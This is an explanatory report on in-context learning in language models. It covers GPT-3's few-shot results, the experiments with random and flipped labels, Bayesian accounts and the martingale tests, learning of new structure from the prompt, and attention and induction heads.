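# In-context learning: how pretrained models adapt to examples in the prompt without changing their weights, and where this fails

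## What in-context learning is

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a task better because of material in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. In the usual case, a person gives a large language model a few worked examples, such as three English phrases with their French translations, followed by a fourth English phrase, and the model continues with the French for the fourth. If the prompt instead contained film reviews, each followed by a verdict, and ended with a new review, the same model would produce a verdict.

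Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In-context learning differed from the usual way of getting a language model to do a new task, which was to collect thousands of labelled examples and change the network's weights until it fitted them.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

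A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Software first splits the text into units called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe this scheme as a compromise between using characters and using whole words in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens.

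The basic operation is to estimate the next token from the ones before it. Multiplying these estimates together gives the probability of a whole text s1, ..., sn:

p(s1, ..., sn) = p(s1) × p(s2 | s1) × ... × p(sn | s1, ..., sn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". During pretraining, an automatic procedure goes through a large body of text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. After pretraining, the weights are frozen. To use the model, software feeds in some text, reads the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

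An answer can draw only on the frozen weights and the context, which is the text in front of the model at that moment. The context window is the maximum length of that text, including the answer as it grows. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

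Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that whatever a model picks up from examples in one call is gone by the next, because no weight has changed. To get the benefit again, the user has to include the examples again. This is hard to notice in a chatbot, because it resends earlier parts of the conversation without showing the user.

### A prompt, line by line

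The text that a user supplies is the prompt. This one comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

The first line is an example, with the input "hello" and the output "bonjour". The second line is another example. The third is the query, an input whose output the model must supply after the arrow.

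If the prompt contained only its last line, the model would have very little to go on. On the open web, "goodbye" and an arrow might precede a Spanish word, a synonym or the name of the next page. Adding the first line makes French far more likely, but the task is still uncertain because "bonjour" is both the translation of "hello" and a natural reply to it. The second line settles this, since a reply to "thank you" would be "de rien" and the prompt has "merci". Both rules give "au revoir" for "goodbye", so you can't tell from this query alone which one the model followed. The examples also show that the answer should be a bare phrase with no explanation.

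Written generally, with k examples and a query x, the model's prediction is

p(y | x1, y1, ..., xk, yk, x)

where each xi is an example input, yi is its output, and y is a candidate answer to the query. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses essentially this formula. Nothing in it is special to examples. It is the next-token calculation from before, applied to a text that someone has arranged in pairs. If y runs to several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues simply computed the probability of each option and took the highest, in most cases after correcting for length.

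Theoretical work usually adds the assumption that an unknown function f maps each example input to its output. In *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025), this is written yi = f(xi), and a prediction is good if it is close to f(x). The model receives only the input-output pairs, not f itself. The function might be a single rule, such as "the capital of country x", or a list of arbitrary labels, such as 1 for dogs and 2 for cats.

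### Earlier networks that learned with fixed weights

The idea that a network could learn without changing its weights is about thirty years older than GPT-3. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) traces it to Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell in 1990. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) showed that ordinary training could produce such a network.

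They used recurrent networks, which contain loops that carry signals from one step to the next. The training data consisted of many different functions, each presented as a long run of examples. At every step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. One family of functions was the quadratics in two variables,

y = ax1² + bx2² + cx1x2 + dx1 + ex2 + f

with the six coefficients anywhere between −1 and 1. After training, the best network could fit a fresh quadratic from about 30 examples. Only one design, the long short-term memory network, succeeded fully.

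On a simpler family, the sixteen possible true-or-false functions of two inputs, the network needed about ten steps. Its error jumped whenever the experimenters switched functions, then quickly fell. Younger and colleagues found that four memory cells held a binary code for the current function. This is closer to picking from a list than to learning something new, whereas the quadratics form a continuous family that no list could cover. In both cases, the signals going round the network's loops held the knowledge of the current function, and the weights held the procedure for acquiring it.

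One drawback, as *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) notes, is that a procedure trained this way is fitted to its family of tasks. It learns efficiently within that family because it has built-in expectations about those tasks.

These networks differ from GPT-3 in their training data. Younger and colleagues deliberately built theirs from functions and examples, while GPT-3's developers used web pages and books. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) criticizes much current theory for still studying networks trained on neat input-output pairs, when real language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text.

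### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

The first signs of in-context learning in large language models were weak. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 pairs in the format "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. It scored 5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, which is slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Any success was perhaps surprising, because the developers had tried to filter pages in other languages out of the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

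GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues tested it under three conditions, none of which touched the weights. Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction and no examples. One-shot prompts contained one example. Few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions, no reference text | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
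| CoQA | Conversational questions about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions, no reference text | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

The CoQA figures are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the others are percentages correct.

On TriviaQA the few-shot score beat a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0 and could search through 21 million documents. The example questions and answers in the prompt don't contain the answer to the next question, so the facts must already have been in the weights. The seven points the examples added presumably came from showing what sort of answer was wanted. The much larger gain on WebQuestions fits this explanation, since Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of its questions or answers was unfamiliar to GPT-3. They left open to what extent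 few-shot prompting teaches a model a task rather than helping it recognise one.

An example can also lower performance, as happened on LAMBADA. The missing word always ends the sentence, but a language model cannot detect this, so it also assigns probability to words that could continue the sentence. The researchers therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3 scored ten points higher with several examples in this format than with no examples. With only one example, GPT-3 and every smaller model they tried scored lower than with none. The researchers guessed that the models needed several examples to recognize the pattern.

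Larger models generally benefited more from examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion weights, and averaged their scores over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot scores rose steadily with size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues caution that this average is not a rigorous measure, but the pattern also appeared in individual tests. When the task was to remove random symbols from a word, for instance, each added example helped the large models more than the small ones. The fill-in-the-blank format that helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20%. Even the largest model did poorly on some tasks. With a full set of examples, GPT-3 was still little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another.

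These numbers are dated. GPT-3 is six years old, and developers now train their models to follow instructions, so many prompts contain no examples. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* still recommends examples for controlling the format and phrasing of answers, and advises always pairing them with clear instructions.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

Brown and colleagues counted learning from both instructions and examples as in-context learning. Later researchers mostly restricted the term to examples. *When Context Sticks* (2026) gives the now common narrow definition, learning a task from a few demonstrations. *Nested Learning* (2025) objects that the formal definition became even narrower, covering only transformers (the network design behind GPT-3) trained to predict the next token. It returns to the general sense of a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given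 context.

Lampinen and colleagues make the fullest case for breadth. On their account, a task calls for in-context learning whenever earlier material reduces the error, or loss, on later predictions by a non-trivial amount. To make this exact, they compare two ideal predictors. One sees everything up to the present step, o1, ..., ot. The other sees only the current observation ot and the step number t. Context matters when the first has the lower average loss:

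E[L(π\*(o1, ..., ot))] < E[L(π\*(ot, t))]

π\* is the best possible way of choosing an output from the available information, L is the loss, and E is the average over all the sequences that might come up. Including the step number excludes tasks whose outputs are always the same fixed series, since these can be done by counting steps, without learning from context.

Many behaviors pass this test, including working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, extending a series of measurements, and answering in the voice of an expert. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes an even broader view and groups in-context learning with statistical models whose coefficients vary with circumstances.

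Lampinen and colleagues concede that this definition may seem too broad for the word "learning" to mean much. They reply that a model has clearly learned something if it reads a truly new definition in its input and then uses it to answer questions correctly, and that simpler cases differ from this one in degree. That seems right, but they also accept that the simpler cases needn't generalise in any interesting way. For example, a model that only counts word sequences adapts to context a little, but nobody would expect it to learn a new task.

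The narrow definition is practical because it describes a setting that experimenters can fully control. They can hold the query fixed while changing the number, order or correctness of the examples, and they know the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from such experiments. From here on, this report uses "in-context learning" in the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

### Fine-tuning, instructions and looking things up

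Fine-tuning also uses examples to adapt a model to a task, but it changes the weights through further training. According to Brown and colleagues, it usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. The result persists from one call to the next and may generalise differently from in-context learning. In test-time training, software briefly trains the model on material from the prompt before producing the answer. This looks the same as in-context learning to the user, but it counts as fine-tuning because the weights change. Lampinen and colleagues, however, regard the distinction as partly a product of how engineers currently build models.

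An instruction such as "Translate English to French" describes the task, whereas with examples the model has to infer it. Instructions alone sometimes work nearly as well as examples, and combining the two often works better than either. In many real prompts, the two are hard to separate. For a grammar-correction test, Brown and colleagues gave no separate instruction, but they labelled each faulty sentence "Poor English input" and each corrected one "Good English output", which more or less amounts to an instruction. Measuring what the examples contributed by themselves would require replacing those labels with neutral ones.

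Looking up a fact means finding an answer that is already in the prompt. CoQA largely tests this, because every question comes with the passage it is about. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples, and adding examples raised its score by only 3.5 points. Lampinen and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a network must reproduce a string of numbers after a delay. The task is almost pure lookup, but a network trained on it can also reproduce strings that were not in its training data. That makes it a minimal in-context learner on the broad definition but not on the narrow one, because the prompt contains no input-output pairs from which to infer a rule.

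## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they left open whether the examples in a prompt teach a model a task or help it recognise one it can already do. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) defined both possibilities precisely in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task and then answers from what it learned in pretraining. A prompt full of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", looks like sentiment classification whichever word follows which review. In task learning, the model infers from the examples an input-output rule that it did not already associate with the inputs. For that, it has to know which output belongs to which input. Pan and colleagues express the difference as a condition on the model's probabilities. A model that only recognises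 tasks satisfies

p(y | x, (x1, y1), ..., (xk, yk)) = p(y | x, {x1, ..., xk}, {y1, ..., yk})

On the left, the model has the examples as input-output pairs, while on the right it has the inputs and outputs as separate, unordered collections. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the outputs among the inputs does not change the model's answer.

Recognition and learning lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so experimenters change the labels to tell them apart. In sentiment classification with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, an ideal recogniser would classify sentiment perfectly but ignore how reviews and labels are paired. An ideal learner would have no prior assumptions about what the labels mean and would follow whatever rule the pairs show.

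| Labels in the prompt | After a good review | After a bad review | Recogniser's accuracy | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | 100% | 100% |
| Random | either | either | 100% | 50% |
| Flipped | negative | positive | 100% | 0% |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows count an answer as right if it matches the review's true sentiment. A perfect learner therefore scores 0% with flipped labels, because it has learned the reversed rule and applies it every time. In the last row, the right answer for a good review is "foo". The recogniser may well identify the task as being about sentiment, but without the pairing it can't determine which nonsense word means what, so it guesses.

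Real models judge sentiment imperfectly, which changes the scores to expect. A model that scores 80% with correct labels would score 20% with flipped ones if it followed the reversal completely.

### Random labels and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the random-label test on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and put 16 examples in each prompt. They counted twelve models because they used each of the six in two ways, estimating either the probability of each label given the text or the probability of the text given each label. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

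Even prompts in which every label was wrong usually beat prompts with no examples. With all-wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of correct examples in multiple choice, though its classification score fell by nearly 10 points. Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. So the models benefited from seeing what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed, which is the information they need to recognise a known task.

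Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. When predicting labels directly, three of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correctly labelled examples, so bad labels could hardly have made them worse there. Min and colleagues also ran the two largest models on only six datasets because of cost.

A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reported an apparently opposite result in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five families of models on seven tasks, with 16 examples per class, and flipped a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat, often above 50% even when every label was flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with fully flipped ones, and that of a model in Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%. Random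 guessing would score about 50%, so these two models must have learned the reversed rule and applied it to most new cases.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size. Their best evidence comes from PaLM, whose three versions share their training data and differ only in size. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, yet its accuracy fell only to about chance, and Wei and colleagues class it as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, and its training, rather than its size, may explain its results.

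Similarly, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" replaced meaningful ones. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the 540-billion-weight model scored well above it.

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. With arbitrary labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so instruction tuning had improved the model's ability to learn from pairs. But with flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model got below chance. A model that fails to follow flipped labels may therefore still be able to learn from examples, but have such a strong prior about the word "positive" that the examples don't outweigh it.

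### Why the two results are compatible

Random and flipped labels test a model in different ways. In a two-class task, assigning labels at random flips about half of them, so the examples that support the labels' usual meaning and those that contradict it roughly cancel out. A model that learns from examples but also has a prior can reasonably fall back on the prior. When all the labels are flipped, every example contradicts the prior, so the evidence against it builds up.

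The studies also used different models. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and small models in the later study likewise answered according to the usual meaning of the labels. Wei and colleagues also used longer prompts, with 32 examples for a two-class task instead of 16.

Pan and colleagues varied model size and the number of examples across 16 classification datasets and three families of models. With random labels, accuracy was above chance but rose little with more weights or more examples. A GPT-3 model with 350 million weights was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight model called OPT needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct, meaningful labels. Because a pretrained model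 tends to associate even "0" with "negative", Pan and colleagues drew a new mapping from classes to arbitrary labels for every prompt to rule out such hints.

The ability to recognise a known task appears early and then levels off, while learning a new one from example pairs needs a bigger model and more examples. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both through pretraining and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

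Arbitrary labels are a weaker test of learning than they seem. A model that already knows what sentiment is only has to work out whether "foo" means good or bad. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might connect the new labels to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. In their experiments, models also did better at sentiment than at judging implication, as you would expect if the model has to know the concept already.

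### Can small models flip their labels?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested whether newer small models also fail to follow flipped labels, as older ones did. Eight open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights did eight classification tasks, with up to eight flipped examples. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that small models "cannot flip their labels", rests mainly on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

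That score of zero is uninformative because Krishna Kumar defines an override as an answer that matches both the true label and the flipped label. In a two-class task these always differ, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

The accuracy figures are more useful, and they don't support the subtitle. These are scores on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, measured against true sentiment:

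| Model | Eight correct examples | One flipped example | Four flipped | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 86.6% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

With eight flipped examples, the most it was given, the base Llama model had started to follow the new rule, giving the reversed answer 62.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still falling steeply at that point. Gemma 3 4B's answers hardly changed. The gap between the two Llama versions fits the finding that instruction tuning strengthens the prior.

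The prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG. When the labels are flipped, this instruction contradicts the examples, so a model that keeps the usual labels is arguably following the instruction. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the subtitle, which is that small models did not fully reverse familiar labels when given eight examples and a conflicting instruction. It does not show what they would do with 32 examples and no instruction.

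### The Bayesian account

This suggests that a model's expectations compete with the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh one against the other, and Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. They treat pretraining text as coming from a mixture of sources, one per task. The text doesn't name the task, so a network must infer it from the preceding words to achieve low loss. It can then infer the task in the same way when those words are examples in a prompt.

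Writing φ for a task, the prediction is an average over all the tasks the model knows:

p(y | examples, x) = Σφ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | examples)

The last factor is the probability of each task given the examples, which is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task.

Suppose the examples in a prompt come from either ordinary sentiment classification or a version with reversed labels. After pretraining, the model's odds for the reversed task are 1 to 9. Labels are noisy, and each example has the correct label for its task 75% of the time. A flipped label is then three times as likely under the reversed task (75% against 25%), so each flipped example multiplies the odds for that task by three.

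| Flipped examples | Odds, unusual to usual | Probability of the unusual task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

After three examples, the model would assign "negative" a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, for a good review. The evidence now outweighs the prior, though the prior still affects the prediction.

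The same arithmetic applies to random labels. A correctly labelled example divides the odds by three, so eight correct and eight flipped examples leave them at 1 to 9. But nine flipped and seven correct examples would make the odds even, and random labelling often produces splits like that. If models work this way, the small drops in performance that Min and colleagues measured mean that the models' priors were much stronger than 9 to 1, or that each example changed the odds by much less than a factor of three.

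Xie and colleagues proved their result for one artificial kind of text, and only in the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended it to a broad class of mixtures and a realistic number of examples. Their proof also covers prompts that list input-output pairs, which look unlike most pretraining text. It assumes that every task gives every token at least some small probability, so that even an unusual prompt is never impossible. It also assumes that neighbouring examples are nearly independent and that the tasks are distinguishable. Under these conditions, the examples re-weight the prior, and the number required grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

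That conclusion follows partly from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers only tasks in the pretraining mixture. It also requires each task to have a prior probability above a fixed minimum, and if that minimum is one in a thousand, there can be at most a thousand tasks. A model choosing from a finite list can only recognise tasks, like the network that Younger and colleagues trained on sixteen true-or-false functions. A family such as their quadratics needs a prior spread over a continuous range, and updating such a prior is hard to distinguish from learning. So whether the Bayesian account describes recognition or learning depends on how finely the prior covers the possible tasks.

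### Testing whether language models update like Bayesians

On average, a Bayesian predictor's predictions don't change when it conditions on examples it generated itself, because those examples contain no new information. In the example above, the probability that the first label will be flipped is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 30%. Suppose the model generates a first example and uses it to predict the next. It generates a flipped label 30% of the time, which raises the probability that the next label will be flipped to 37.5%. The other 70% of the time it generates a correct label, which lowers that probability to 26.8%. The weighted average is still 30%.

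Statisticians call this the martingale property. For observations z1, ..., zn whose order carries no information, it requires

p(next observation = z | z1, ..., zn) = p(k-th observation from now = z | z1, ..., zn)

for every k. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used it as a test. They gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a run of data, let them continue it many times over, and checked whether the continuations drifted.

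After 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, most models stayed within the range of a true Bayesian predictor for the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left that range more often when they generated 100 flips. Every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, even over short runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

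Falck and colleagues also checked the models' uncertainty. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty shrinks at a known rate as data accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than this, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues take this to falsify the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right if the claim is that it is exactly Bayesian. If a drug company used such a model to fill in the missing patients of a trial, the forecast could depend on the order in which the model filled them in. But few people would expect a network to follow the rule exactly, and small errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues make the same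 point, so they relied mostly on short runs.

The test assumes that order is irrelevant, which is true of coin flips but rarely of ordinary text. A Bayesian predictor with a reasonable prior over web pages might therefore treat a row of zeros and ones as a pattern to continue, and fail the test. To pass, it would have to infer that this particular text is a list of independent draws. The results are still compatible with the looser idea that examples shift weight between tasks a model already knows. I would use the exact formulas to predict the direction of the effects, but not their size.

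### Why error can rise before it falls

A model can perform worse with one example than with none, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, explain such drops in performance with a Bayesian model in which tasks come in groups. Each task is a linear function, y = w · x plus noise, and the values of w cluster around a few centres. Each group also has its own typical inputs.

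As examples arrive, an ideal predictor makes two adjustments. It changes the weight πm of each group m, and it moves its estimate wm for that group away from the centre, towards the function that fits the examples. Its prediction combines them:

ŷ = (π1w1 + ... + πMwM) · x

Lin and Lee call in-context learning "task retrieval" (their term for recognition) when the change in weights dominates, and "task learning" when the change in the estimates dominates.

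If the groups are tight, the weights change much faster. Every example multiplies them, as it multiplied the odds above, whereas the estimates creep. In one dimension, with inputs of size 1 and examples that follow a function w\* exactly, Lin and Lee's formula for the estimate after k examples reduces to

(wm + kδw\*) / (1 + kδ)

where wm is the group's original centre and δ is the variance of tasks within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. With δ at 1/81, nine examples move the estimate a tenth of the way to w\*, and it takes 81 to move it halfway.

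The error can grow when the weights favour the wrong group. Inputs also count as evidence, so if those in the prompt resemble the inputs of a misleading group, the first few examples raise that group's weight and increase the error. The error falls again once there are enough examples to move the estimates. Lin and Lee prove that the error must rise if the groups are tight enough and using the most misleading task alone gives a larger error than answering with no examples.

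They found a case of this in GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the English question "What is the color of apple?", its Korean translation, and then the same English question about a banana. The correct continuation was a Korean translation of the second question, but GPT-3.5 answered it, writing the Korean for "The color of bananas is yellow." The input looked like a question to answer, and one translation example was not enough to outweigh that.

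GPT-3's recovery on LAMBADA, once it had several examples, is less clearly a case of task learning, because filling in blanks is a familiar exercise. If the extra examples only helped GPT-3 recognise the format, as Brown and colleagues guessed, then it first recognised a wrong task and later the right one, without learning anything new.

A test on GPT-4 separates the two better. Lin and Lee supplied examples of a modified form of addition and measured the error against both ordinary and modified addition:

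| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error against ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error against modified addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

GPT-4 mostly did ordinary addition when given two examples that followed a different rule, but mostly followed the examples when given 16. Adding examples with these wrong answers improved its accuracy at ordinary addition up to a point, then reduced it. Lin and Lee argue that earlier experiments missed the decline because their prompts contained too few examples.

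### Graphs that exist only in the prompt

Modified addition is still close to addition. A harder test would use a rule that pretraining doesn't cover, and researchers have built one by placing a different fruit at each of the 16 points of a four-by-four grid. The model never sees the grid and could not have learned the fruits' positions from text on the web. It gets a list of fruits from a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring point, and then some pairs such as "lime" and "cucumber", where the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. It then gets a new fruit and has to supply the partner.

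In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open models often encoded structure they had learned in context but struggled to use it. Even the best closed reasoning models were unreliable at using it.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, got much better results by adding complete worked cases, or "shots", to the prompt. Each shot had its own walk of 48 to 80 fruits, its own pairs and its own answer, with the fruits in new positions. The zero-shot prompt had no worked cases but still contained the query's walk and pairs. With 32 shots, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy. The researchers had turned off its reasoning and capped its replies at 16 tokens, so it had no room to work out the answer in writing.

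They closed off some obvious shortcuts. Moving two steps instead of one stops a model from copying a neighbour out of the walk, and they dropped queries whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the query fruit in the list. One shortcut remained on the four-by-four grid, where the six pairs and the query fruit together use up 13 of the 16 fruits. A model that has learned that the answer is never a fruit already used there can rule out those 13 and guess among the other three, which gives it a one-in-three chance without any knowledge of the grid.

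Models did use this shortcut. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, small open models from the Qwen3 family did almost as well as before. The closed models did clearly worse on shuffled walks. When their answers were among the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than the one in three expected by chance, and their accuracy rose with more shots. Elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement, but the strongest models were also using the layout.

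That is task learning, as defined at the start of this section. The link between one fruit and another existed only in the prompt, so GPT-6.1-Terra must have inferred it there. Random answers in the worked cases also substantially lowered the Qwen3 models' scores, unlike the random sentiment labels that Min and colleagues tried.

The role of the 32 extra cases is less clear. They contain no facts about where the query's fruits are, and measurements inside the Qwen3 models recovered the grid equally well with or without them. The cases seem to have shown the models what to do with a layout the models had already worked out. Grids and moves to the right are common in pretraining text, so the models may have recognised that procedure rather than learned it. The experiment is good evidence that a current model can learn a new set of links from its prompt, but much weaker evidence that it can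 learn a new kind of procedure for using them.

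## How a network with fixed weights can compute a learned rule

If a rule appears only in the prompt, the weights can't contain it, so the network has to hold it in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every input. In the recurrent networks of Younger and colleagues, activations fed back through loops carried the current function. GPT-style transformers have no such loops, but they keep a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token in the context, and attention lets each position use the hidden states before it.

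### Attention as a weighted lookup

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. In the first, units called attention heads move information between positions. In the second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

An attention head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three fixed matrices, which gives three vectors: a query vector, a key and a value. (Every position has a query vector, so this isn't the same thing as the query at the end of a few-shot prompt.) The head then scores each available position by taking the dot product of its key with the current query vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by those numbers:

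output = a1v1 + ... + anvn, where ai = exp(q · ki) / (exp(q · k1) + ... + exp(q · kn))

Suppose the query vector is (3, 0) and two earlier positions have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 10 and 20. The scores are 3 and 0, softmax converts them to about 95% and 5%, and the output is about 10.5. A lookup table would return exactly 10, the value whose key matches.

The three matrices are weights and stay fixed after training. The 95% and 5% are activations that change with the prompt, but they determine how strongly one position influences another, as weights would in a simpler network.

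### Induction heads

The best understood use of this lookup is to continue a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The hidden state at "sat" now records that the previous token was "cat".
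2. At the final "cat", a head in a later layer produces a query vector that matches positions whose previous token was "cat". The best match is "sat".
3. That head copies "sat" to the final position, which raises its probability as the next token.

Once the model has added "sat", the same steps produce "on" and then the rest of the sentence. The head in the later layer is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where nothing from pretraining could help predict the next token. The weights contain only the general procedure of finding what followed the current token last time and predicting it again, while the fact that "sat" followed "cat" exists only in the activations.

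The circuit needs two layers because the later head searches for information that the earlier one has written. Olsson and colleagues used this requirement to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. One-layer models showed little in-context learning. The researchers then altered the attention mechanism so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

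In ordinary models with more than one layer, the ability appeared abruptly. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference in loss grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning on this measure. With induction heads, the models also began to make the errors expected from copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

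Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of the circuit, which matches similar items instead of identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning in large models. With film reviews, such a head could find earlier reviews that resemble the new one and copy their labels. But the researchers did not remove heads from their largest models, and they described their evidence there as correlational. They also suggested that the timing might instead reflect models learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

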